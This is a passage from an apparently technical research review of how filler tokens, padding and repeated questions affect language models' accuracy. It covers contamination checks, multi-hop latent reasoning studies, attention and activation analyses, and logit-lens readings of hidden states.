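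Researchers should prefill the answer wherever the interface allows it, limit the length of the output and record the total number of tokens. They should keep responses that exceed the limit in the results as a separate category, because writing too much is a different failure from multiplying wrongly. Including a few problems that the model can solve only with written reasoning, such as the four-hop questions, can help detect reasoning that the interface doesn't report.

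Padded and unpadded prompts should also go to the same host, with the same model version and sampling settings. Even the randomness setting can determine whether a response is valid. With randomness turned off, Gemini 3 Pro consistently reasoned before answering the question about Euler and the cube, but with a little randomness it sometimes answered immediately.

Some of these controls are becoming harder to apply to commercial models. Opus 4.6 does not accept a prefill, and Google's interface returns an error for the "minimal" reasoning setting on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open models on their own machines, where they can see every token the model produces.

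## Tests for contaminated problems and memorised shortcuts

Checking a model's output cannot reveal that it memorised a test problem and its answer in training. Such contamination raises scores, but it can produce a gain from padding only if the model has memorised some answers imperfectly and padding helps it retrieve them.

### When a leaked answer can create an uplift

Suppose that a share m of the problems in a test leaked into the training data. Then

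uplift on the test = m × uplift on leaked problems + (1 − m) × uplift on fresh problems.

If the model always recalls the leaked answers, padding can't raise its score on those problems, so the first term is zero. Contamination then makes the uplift smaller.

If better recall of leaked problems explained all of Claude Opus 4.5's 5.8-point gain on competition problems, padding would not raise accuracy on fresh problems at all. It would have to raise accuracy on the leaked problems by 58 points if they made up a tenth of the set, or by 11.6 points if they made up half.

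Padding helps models recall facts. When Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions built from templates, repeating "Let me think." raised its accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. In one example from their other dataset, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It was still wrong after one "Let me think." but gave the correct year, 2018, after many repetitions.

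If padding helped Opus 4.5 recall contest answers as much as it helped Gemini on EntityQuestions, about 60% of the competition problems would have to be leaked to explain its gain. That is a large share, but the two models and the two kinds of recall may differ too much for the estimate to rule out this explanation.

The effect of padding length doesn't distinguish recall from calculation either. On the harder of the two fact sets, the benefit grew until the padded input reached about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards. Opus 4.5's maths scores similarly rise and then fall as the filler gets longer.

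Padding might help most with answers that a model saw only rarely in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that written reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. If padding works similarly, a problem that appeared once on an obscure website is more likely to cause false uplift than a famous one that the model can already recall reliably.

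### Replacing leaked contest problems

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt first considered three public sources of problems: the MATH collection by Hendrycks and colleagues, past AIME papers, and past papers from the AMC, the qualifying contests for the AIME. Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of these problems right when answering immediately, and its solve rate was unrelated to their difficulty. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that works out its answers should fail more often on harder problems.

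Greenblatt therefore assembled the set of 907 problems. Alongside the MATHCOUNTS and Hungarian problems, it includes about 40 from the most recent HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The HMMT problems are newer than the models' training data. The others are obscure or easy, so AI companies are less likely to have deliberately trained on them. Most of the sources do not print the answer next to the problem. Greenblatt has not published the set, to keep it from leaking.

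On these problems, the solve rates of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 fell smoothly as estimated difficulty and solving time rose. This held within each of the three sources, and Greenblatt saw no large differences between the sources at a given difficulty. The comparison with HMMT is the most useful, because a model that had memorised many of the older problems should do better on them than on equally hard new ones.

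These checks would catch heavy leakage but could miss a small amount. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of each group leaks and the model always recalls those answers, its scores become 82% and 28%, so accuracy still falls steeply from easy to hard problems. The difficulty estimates came from Opus 4.5, which might rate a problem as easy because it has memorised the answer. This bias is probably not strong, because its ratings did not track its success on the leaked contests.

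The 40 HMMT problems are too few to measure uplift on their own, since a gain of 5.8 points is about two more correct answers.

Greenblatt guesses that most of the 907 problems are in the training data, usually without their answers, and that a minority probably appear with answers. Many may also closely resemble problems the models have memorised. Greenblatt is confident that the set is not strongly contaminated but thinks contamination could still materially affect the results.

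### Generated problems have no stored answers

Randomly generated problems largely avoid these doubts. Even the shortest of Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions contain six numbers, which can be chosen in about 62 trillion ways before counting the choices of operation and brackets. A model will almost never have seen the same expression before, yet Opus 4.5 gains more from filler on these expressions than on the competition problems.

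The four-digit multiplications that Baherwani and colleagues used are slightly weaker evidence, because there are only 81 million of them and a company could include a sizeable share of them in computer-generated training data.

Filler also helps on the systems of equations that Brauer and colleagues used. These have random values and nonsense variable names, so the model has no fact to retrieve.

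Stored answers therefore can't be the only reason padding raises scores. Memory may still contribute, because padding might help a model recall small products such as 7 × 8, which it has surely memorised. But the model would still have to combine them into an answer that wasn't in its training data.

Even if a model gains on generated problems, its gain on competition problems may have a different cause. Opus 4.5 gains on both, and a single cause is the simpler explanation. Qwen3-235B gains from repeats on competition problems but not on generated arithmetic, so its gain could still come from recalling leaked answers.

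### Shortcuts in multi-hop questions

A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without chaining the facts, even if it has never seen the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Chaining the facts means recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many documents, so a model could answer from that association alone. It could also ignore the name and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

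To exclude the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and kept only questions whose first and last items never appeared in the same document. The resulting dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. To exclude guessing, they removed the specific name from each question ("in the year the person was born") and discarded cases where the model still gave the right answer. They then measured how often a model answered the two-hop question correctly when it knew both facts separately.

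Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest of the 41 models tested when answering immediately, at only 8.4% and 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. On a similar dataset without the safeguards, immediate-answer scores averaged about three times as high across several models. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset about celebrities, the first and last items appeared together in a single public training collection.

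The low averages combine very different scores for different types of question. The two best models scored above 80% when the linking fact was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", but only about 6% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES link through a year, so the average mostly reflects the harder type. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions.

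Searching public documents can't guarantee that a commercial model's training data never contained two items together. For OLMo 7B, a small open model, Yang and colleagues could check the entire training data. They found 110 suitable questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. Even a small model can therefore combine facts without a shortcut, but it rarely does.

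### Invented facts rule out shortcuts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked two-hop questions, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. The training data included 450 sets of facts with the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to answer such questions, and 243 sets whose two-hop question was held back for the test.

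The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. One of the smaller models may have failed because the second fact sat in an earlier layer than the first, so the model could not look them up in order. The researchers tried forcing the facts into the right order by training different layers on each, and also tried rewarding the model for representing the linking person internally, but neither helped.

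Llama 3 8B could combine the two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A shortcut could arise in ordinary training because a document containing both facts lets the model learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

Llama also answered some two-hop questions correctly when only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers taught it, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the questions correctly. It could not have memorised these answers, so it must have combined the facts.

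Balesni and colleagues do not know why models can combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but not two invented facts. They suggest that a model may store "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question and need it in another form to look up the next fact, but this doesn't explain why models succeed when only one fact is invented. They warn that artificial training can cause failures that would not occur with ordinary knowledge, just as shortcuts can cause false successes.

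Neither study tested padding. They show that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but that a high score on questions about real facts is weak evidence that a model has done so unless the researcher has controlled for shortcuts.

### Greenblatt's safeguards

Greenblatt's multi-hop questions, on which filler gives large gains, use real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes several precautions against shortcuts. The hops link unrelated subjects, such as chemical elements and film awards, and no question uses the same type of hop twice. Both the intermediate and final answers vary too widely for guessing to work well. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which models may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning two hops into one.

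Unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt did not search training documents for items that appear together, and some items probably do. For example, one question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus technetium's atomic number. The answer is George de Hevesy, who pioneered radioactive tracers, and technetium is now a widely used tracer in medicine, so a history of nuclear medicine could easily mention both.

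Such a link is much less likely for three-hop questions. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question asking for the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate in Literature was born, where the year of the prize was given as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. That year is 1957, and the winner, Albert Camus, was born on the 7th. A model would not learn to link "lanthanum" with "7" from a document that contained both.

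Older models' low scores also suggest that useful shortcuts are rare in this dataset. GPT-4 should have been able to use common associations too, but it solved only 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Newer models may have learned more of these associations, but shortcuts could explain the gain from filler only if filler also made them easier to use.

A different weakness of the question about Euler's age and the faces of a cube is that it was public for almost three years before Greenblatt's test. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, posted it on the prediction site Manifold in January 2023. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 each got it wrong in all 128 attempts, so they had not learned the answer from its publication, but Gemini 3 Pro could have been trained on different data. Gemini's 36.0% score with filler on newly generated questions of the same form is better evidence that it can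 combine such facts.

### Whether filler helps to retrieve facts or combine them

If filler helped only with retrieval, any test with leaked answers would be suspect, but leaked answers would matter much less if filler helped only with combining.

There is good evidence that both better retrieval and better calculation contribute to the gains. The questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments mostly require a single fact, so the gains there must come largely from better retrieval. Brauer and colleagues found gains on equations that require no facts, which must have another cause, most likely better calculation.

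Results on questions that need both a fact and a calculation are harder to interpret. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 add a number to a numerical fact, even though Brauer and colleagues had kept only facts that the model reliably recalled on their own. This suggests that filler helped with the addition, but a fact may be harder to retrieve when the model must also use it in a sum. Examining the models' hidden states is a more direct way to tell whether filler helps with retrieval or addition.

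In multi-hop questions, the second retrieval depends on a result the model has not written down. Opus 4.5 can name the 1943 Nobel winner when the question gives the year, but it may fail when it has to work out the year internally. If filler helps in the second case, "retrieving" and "combining" may describe the same step.

Errors in longer sums suggest that Gemini 3 Pro has trouble retrieving facts as well as adding numbers. When it added the numbers from several facts with filler in the prompt, its totals tended to be too low, especially with three or four facts. Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes skips a fact. Random mistakes in addition should make totals too high about as often as too low.

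### Comparing leaked and fresh problems

Since padding can help both recall and calculation, the way to measure the effect of contamination is to compare the uplift on leaked problems with the uplift on equally hard fresh ones:

difference of differences = (leaked, padded − leaked, unpadded) − (fresh, padded − fresh, unpadded).

The following figures are invented:

| What padding does | Leaked problems | Uplift | Fresh problems | Uplift | Difference of differences |
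|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps solve problems, not recall answers | 70% → 76% | 6 | 45% → 51% | 6 | 0 |
| Helps recall answers, not solve problems | 70% → 76% | 6 | 45% → 45% | 0 | 6 |
| Helps with both | 70% → 79% | 9 | 45% → 51% | 6 | 3 |

In every row, contamination raises the unpadded score by 25 points, so that increase can't be used to identify why padding raises scores. In the last row, 6 of the 9 points that padding adds on leaked problems would have appeared without the leak, and the other 3 come from better recall. If half the problems in a test had leaked, padding would raise the overall score by 7.5 points, 1.5 of them due to contamination.

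It is hard to find problems that differ only in whether they leaked. Old and new rounds of the same contest can be compared if the contest has not become harder. A researcher could also write new problems and train an open model on a random half of them, with their answers. Random selection makes the two halves comparable, but Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not use answers learned this way as it uses those from its original training.

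The leaked problems should also be ones that the model only partly remembers, so that its unpadded scores on leaked and fresh problems are closer. If the scores are far apart, the conclusion can depend on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. Suppose padding raises the score on leaked problems from 95% to 97% and on fresh ones from 45% to 51%. The difference of differences is −4 points, which suggests that padding doesn't help recall, but padding has removed 40% of the errors on leaked problems and only 11% of those on fresh ones.

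The test needs many problems. Filler changed whether Opus 4.5 was right on roughly 12% of the competition problems. At that rate, with 1,000 leaked and 1,000 fresh problems, the difference between filler's effects on the two sets would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A true difference of 6 points would be easy to detect, but one of 3 points would be only about twice the standard error.

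## Experiments in which the model may write out its working

When a model must answer at once, padding can raise its score only by changing how the model processes the prompt. If the model may write out its working, padding can also change what it writes. A small change in the first few words can lead to a different solution and so to a different answer. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct | prompt) = Σ P(working | prompt) × P(correct | prompt, working),

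summed over all the solutions that the model might write.

In an invented example, a model sets up equations for half the questions and gets 80% of those right. For the other half, it guesses from a rough sketch and gets 30% right, so its overall score is 55%. If padding makes it set up equations for 60% of the questions, its score rises to 60%, even though it is no better at either method and has done no work on the question at the padding positions.

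### Slashes in front of the question

Shi and colleagues placed a run of slashes between the system prompt and the question. They tested six open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024, which has 30. They report the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

| Model | MATH-500, no filler | MATH-500, slashes | Uplift | AIME 2024, no filler | AIME 2024, slashes | Uplift |
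|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.9 | 65.9 | +2.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.3 | 74.6 | +2.3 | 23.1 | 23.3 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 52.7 | 53.1 | +0.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 39.5 | 42.1 | +2.6 | 7.8 | 12.3 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 42.1 | +0.3 | 7.9 | 9.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.3 | 81.7 | +0.4 | 17.6 | 22.8 | +5.2 |

The models could write out their reasoning, and the sample outputs show several steps before the answer. One problem shows the graph of y = 2 sin(3x + π) + 1 and asks for the smallest possible phase constant. Without slashes, the model wrote that the curve starts at its maximum and answered π/2. With slashes, it wrote that the curve starts at its minimum and correctly answered π. Both descriptions are wrong because the curve starts halfway between its minimum and maximum, so the model reached the correct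 answer by luck.

In another example, the model had to find the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶. Without slashes, it wrote a Python program, made up the program's output and got the answer wrong. With slashes, it expanded the expression by hand and correctly answered 13,535. The slashes changed the method the model wrote out, which could not happen in a test that requires an immediate answer.

All twelve scores rise, but most of the gains are small. The average gain on MATH-500 is 1.3 points, or six to seven problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain there, 5.2 points, is about one and a half problems, and the average gain is less than one. Repeated runs reduce the noise from random sampling, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

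Five runs of the 30 AIME problems give 150 answers, so every average should be a multiple of 0.67 points. Eleven of the twelve averages are not, which could be because the researchers drew more than one answer per problem in each run.

The choice of filler length is a bigger concern. Shi and colleagues tried lengths from 0 to 70 tokens on MATH-500. Accuracy fluctuated at short lengths and fell sharply when the filler was too long. They compared slashes with question marks using the best-performing length for each. Picking the best of several lengths produces a gain even if filler does nothing useful. If each length changed the result on a random 10% of the 500 problems, helping as often as it hurt, the best of seven lengths would beat the unpadded score by about 1.9 points in a single run.

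The unpadded scores also vary, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 35.4%, 41.8% or 43.0% on MATH-500 in different parts of the paper. That spread is wider than any gain in the main results. Even at their best length, question marks lowered the MATH-500 scores of the two Qwen maths models by 5.4 and 2.8 points. The evidence therefore suggests that some filler before the question helps some small models, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

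### How filler could rescale and shift attention

Shi and colleagues trace the gain to the first layer, where filler rescales and shifts the attention output. The size of both effects depends on how much attention the slashes draw. Take one token of the question. Let S be the sum of its exponentiated attention scores over the original tokens it can attend to, and R the same sum over the slashes. Without slashes, its attention output is o. With them, it is

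o′ = λo + b, where λ = S / (S + R).

The term b is the slashes' contribution, the average of their value vectors weighted by the attention they receive. If the slashes take 10% of the attention, λ is 0.9. A random sentence would add varied vectors that carry their own meaning, instead of nearly the same vector everywhere. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason random sentences did not help while 55 repetitions of "he" did.

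The result then passes through the first layer's feed-forward network, where an activation function squashes many values to nearly zero. After the change, Shi and colleagues found fewer near-zero activations and more large ones in three models. They also found that in MATH-500, digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens. They suggest that the model represents these tokens too weakly and that spreading out the activations strengthens their representations.

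The measured spread is better evidence for this than the accompanying mathematical argument. The argument treats b as random noise, drawn afresh each time, that adds variance. But slashes add roughly the same vector to every token, and adding a constant to a set of numbers doesn't change their variance. The rescaling is guaranteed to raise the variance only when λ changes by more than a threshold amount.

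To test the account, the researchers built the Activation Redistribution Module (ARM), which imitates the effect without any padding. It finds first-layer activations close to zero and pushes each one outward by a random amount, keeping its sign. The results were similar to those with slashes:

| Model and test | Unchanged | Slashes | ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
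| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

ARM has settings for how many activations to move and how far, and Shi and colleagues chose them separately for each model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the width of the "near-zero" band is 0.1 on MATH-500, 0.05 on AIME 2024 and 0.13 on AIME 2025. For some model-benchmark pairs that did not improve, they list no settings and report an unchanged score. A method tuned this way will rarely appear to do harm, so the consistent gains are weaker evidence than they seem.

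If the account is right, all the useful change happens at the question's own tokens, and the gain does not depend on question-specific computation at the padding before the question, where the model could not do any. ARM adds no extra positions, so they cannot be necessary for a gain of this size. That does not prove that slashes and ARM work in the same way, since any mild disturbance might lead a model to write different solutions. ARM did make the models' outputs more varied, and it raised the chance that at least one of three attempts was correct.

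### Random vectors change the first words

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests mild disturbance more directly. A model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The researchers inserted 10, 15 or 20 random vectors, which they call random soft prompts. These resemble real embeddings in mean and variance but correspond to no word. Other researchers train inserted vectors to improve reasoning, but using random ones instead did not consistently lower accuracy.

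Random vectors usually changed maths scores little on models already tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 73.0% on MATH-500 without them and 74.1% with them placed after the prompt. But placing them before the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 85.8% to 76.3%.

The largest gains came when base models, which have had no instruction tuning, were tested with prompts in a chat format they were not trained to use. Putting random vectors before the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 34.4% to 61.6%, and putting them after the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 52.2% to 69.4%. It looks as if the test's unfamiliar format had lowered the scores and the vectors recovered part of the loss, even though they contain no instructions or examples.

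The vectors act mainly at the start of the solution. They flatten the probabilities for the first token and reorder the candidates. About 22% of the probability moved to tokens outside the original ten favourites. The effect then fades because the model's own text competes for attention. With L random vectors and n real tokens, the random vectors' share of attention is

share = L / (L + rn),

where r is how strongly the average real token draws attention compared with the average random one. With 20 vectors and r = 5, the share is 3.8% when there are 100 real tokens and 0.2% when there are 2,000. The value of r also changes as the model writes, but the measured share does decline.

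Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, can flatten the first-token probabilities about as much as random vectors do, but the solutions are much less accurate. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.8% at a temperature of 2, compared with 73.3% for random vectors at a temperature of 1. This comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because a high temperature disturbs every token, while the vectors mostly disturb the first few.

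More varied openings give a model more chances to find a correct solution. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct made 16 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The model solved 6 problems without random vectors, 9 when every attempt used the same vectors and 11 when each attempt had new ones. A fixed row of slashes is most like using the same vectors for every attempt, which gave no benefit on MATH-500.

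Random vectors usually made little difference on short-answer multiple-choice tests. With them, two general-purpose Qwen models scored within 0.3 points of their unpadded results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but gained 2 to 6 points on two coding tests. We would expect this if the benefit comes through the text the model writes, although code and factual questions differ in other ways too.

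### Two tokens worth as much as reinforcement learning

The first words of a reply can affect accuracy far more than the gains from slashes suggest. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let the model write the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's reply with a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's reply with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its reinforcement-trained version.

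Wang and colleagues chose their openings without using the test answers. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 training problems with each of 20 likely openings. They then kept the opening whose solutions agreed most often on the final answer, and used it on every benchmark. This makes the result much harder to attribute to selection than the gains from slashes or ARM.

Longer solutions explain only part of the gain. The "Okay" opening increased Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but responses with it still scored higher than ordinary ones when the researchers cut both off at the same length, for cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Some other openings produced solutions twice as long as those with "Okay" but scored below the model's normal level.

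Wang and colleagues traced the effect to training data. In one late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the computer-generated reasoning examples begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for that stage and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When the reply began with "Chicken", accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data. "Chicken" had become a cue for careful working purely through its association with the reasoning examples.

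These tokens are part of the reply, not padding in the prompt, but they show how padding could act. Half of Olmo's correct answers begin with the full stop and line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. Since overall accuracy is 42%, replies with that opening are right about 72% of the time and all others about 30%. If padding raised the share of replies with that opening from 29% to 32%, accuracy would rise by about 1.3 points, the average gain from slashes on MATH-500. Slashes may have this effect in the models that Shi and colleagues tested; this is a conjecture, but the change required is very small.

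### When filler starts to help during training

If the response to filler depends on associations from training, it should change as training proceeds. Jang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-13B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with and without 64 line breaks as filler. The filler lowered accuracy through most of pretraining and began to help slightly only in the later part of the second and final pretraining stage. In all 14 versions saved during instruction tuning, accuracy was about 1 point higher with the filler.

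Jang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually learns to use the extra space for computation. The result would fit equally well if the model were learning to tolerate odd prompts or to treat line breaks as a cue. One percentage point is about 12 of the 1,172 questions. The 14 checkpoints are versions of one model answering the same questions, so their results are not independent.

In this comparison, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models wrote no working. They also let models write free-form answers to maths problems, with mixed results. As filler increased, Llama-3.1-8B at first lost accuracy on MATH-500, then improved markedly at 256 tokens. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose at first and then fell. Qwen2.5-14B barely benefited on either benchmark.

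### Why a second copy of the question is not empty padding

In the problem "A train has 8 carriages with 60 seats and 3 with 40. How many seats do the larger carriages have?", the model processes "3 with 40" before it reaches the question, so it cannot yet identify this detail as irrelevant. If the prompt states the problem twice, the model can attend to the question in the first copy when it processes the second "3 with 40".

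Dots after a question can also attend to all of it, but they have no content, so the model must first draw information from the question into their positions. A second copy of the question supplies the numbers and names again at the bottom layer. A gain from repeating the question can therefore come from the extra positions, a better reading of the early words, or the added emphasis.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, were among the first to test repeating the question. Their method, RE2, follows the question with "Read the question again:" and a second copy of it. In Llama 2, words in the second copy clearly attended to words in the first copy that come later in the question. RE2 raised the score of davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, on GSM8K from 19.5% to 24.8% with an ordinary prompt and from 59.0% to 61.6% with chain of thought.

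With ChatGPT, much of the benefit seems to have come from the added phrase. A plain second copy of the question raised its GSM8K score with chain of thought from 78.8% to 79.4%, while a copy introduced by "Read the question again:" raised it to 80.6%. With RE2, the written working also reused more of the question's wording. Accuracy was highest with two or three readings and fell with further copies, partly because the model started repeating the question in its reply.

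Leviathan and colleagues found that, in newer models, repeats help mainly when the model does not reason step by step:

| Instruction to the model | Tests | Wins for two copies | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not reason | 70 | 47 | 23 | 0 |
| Think step by step | 28 | 5 | 22 | 1 |

At the 10% significance threshold, chance would produce about three wins or losses in the second row. Leviathan and colleagues explain why there were almost no gains by noting that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model writes a second copy itself. Without reasoning, the second copy did not lengthen the replies, so longer working cannot explain the 47 wins.

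Which words a prompt repeats matters more than how many it repeats. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated only the 15% of tokens that were hardest for a model to predict from the preceding text, as measured by −log P(token | earlier tokens). Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with the ordinary prompt, 68.5% when the whole prompt was repeated and 68.3% when only the selected tokens were. In a separate test, repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less.

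The method introduces the selected words with "Pay attention to these key tokens", which could act as a cue. But if the cue alone were responsible, random tokens should have worked as well. Widjaja and colleagues also found that a full second copy can hurt performance, with Qwen's score on MMLU falling from 62.5% to 60.3%.

Some evidence counts against the explanation that repeats help by letting early words attend to later ones. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, tested five models on reading comprehension and general knowledge. Putting the question both before and after the passage, so that every word of the passage could attend to it, worked no better than putting it only at the end. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 63% either way. Stating the question three or five times produced no statistically significant gain in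 any arrangement of question and passage.

The results may differ because the studies used different prompts and tasks. Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, while Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt and saw their largest gains on tasks such as finding the 25th name in a list. In reading comprehension, a model can search the passage when it reaches the question at the end, so having the question beforehand is less useful. With 500 questions per dataset, Shaier and colleagues could also easily have missed a gain of 1 or 2 points.

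### Why filler before the question seems to help only here

Filler before the question raised scores for the models that Shi and colleagues tested, but not for Claude Opus 4.5 when it had to answer immediately. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the immediate-answer tests by Baherwani and colleagues were too noisy to detect a gain of 1.3 points, the average gain from slashes on MATH-500. Those tests do show that filler before the question helps Claude less than filler after it.

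Written working could also affect how much padding helps. A slight change in the model's state may switch it from writing a made-up program to doing algebra, and hundreds of later tokens then build on that choice. When the model must answer immediately, the same change can only slightly shift the probabilities of possible answers, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour the right one. The results with random vectors fit this explanation, since the gains came mostly on tasks with long outputs.

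The models differ as well. Shi and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and small models may have more poor default ways of answering that a disturbance can disrupt. If so, filler before the question would barely raise Claude's scores, even when Claude could write out its working.

The opposite results for filler *after* the question have a simpler cause. When Shi and colleagues moved the slashes to the end of the input, accuracy fell to zero because the model kept writing slashes. Jang and colleagues saw a similar failure when filler followed the word "Answer:", but not when "Answer:" came last. Immediate-answer tests usually end with such a word, which stops the model from continuing the filler. The zero score was therefore caused by how the prompt ended and isn't evidence that a model can't use filler after a question for computation.

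## What measurements inside models show

Question-specific computation and a general change in a model's internal state can raise its score by the same amount, so accuracy alone cannot show what the model does at the filler positions. Two studies from July 2026 therefore examined the hidden states of open models. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B. The results of the two studies seem to conflict.

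### Attention shifts from the question to the filler

At each layer, a transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each "attention head". Brauer and colleagues combined DeepSeek V3's weights across heads and totalled them for each part of the prompt, to see which text the model draws on when it answers. They used 100 questions for each amount of filler, all like "the age at which Mozart died plus 93".

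With or without filler, 70–90% of the answer position's attention went to the system prompt and the five solved examples. Filler changed how the rest was divided. At layer 40, the question received 15.8% of the attention in an unpadded prompt but only 3–4% in a padded one. Ten dots received 13%, and a hundred received 18%. In the middle layers, the dots gave 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots gave 19–23% to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that carries information from the question to the filler and from the filler to the answer.

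The dots take attention mostly from the question, so the question's share falls further than it would if they drew proportionally on all the other text. In that case, a hundred dots taking 18% of the attention would lower the question's share from 15.8% to about 13%. One simple explanation could be that some heads attend more to whatever text came last, which is the question in an unpadded prompt and the filler in a padded one.

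Models often attend heavily to tokens with almost no content, such as the marker at the start of a text, so a large share of attention doesn't prove that the dots hold anything useful. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines these "attention sinks" as tokens that receive much attention but contribute little. Since a head's attention weights must sum to one, a sink absorbs weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

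Jang and colleagues mapped attention in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, on a medical multiple-choice question with 16 filler tokens. In the middle layers, some filler tokens attended strongly to the word "kinase" and to parts of the answer options. Jang and colleagues conclude that filler takes part in interpreting the question. The map shows that information could flow from those words to the filler tokens, but not that the model used it.

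### Reading numbers at the filler positions

To find out what the filler positions hold, Brauer and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its top-layer vectors into words. It rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a vector from an earlier layer. In the notation of Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on such methods, the scores are

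LogitLens(h) = W_U norm(h),

where h is the hidden state, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A high score for "74" means that the vector already points towards that number, even if the model's next token will be a dot. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had applied the lens to transformers trained to solve 3SUM over filler. Brauer and colleagues applied it to large models with no known training of that kind.

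Take the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", followed by the label "Filler:" and ten dots. The answer is 74 + 6 = 80. On the 244 questions of this type that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, out of 1,000, the clearest readings were:

1. At the "Filler:" label, in layer 50, the top-scoring number was the first fact (74 in this example) in 78.7% of cases.
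2. At one of the dots, in layer 51, it was the second fact (6) in 57.8% of cases.
3. At the answer position, in layer 59, it was the sum (80) in 88.5% of cases.

These are the best readings from many combinations of layer and position, but picking the best can't explain them, because a random number from 1 to 100 would match only about 1% of the time.

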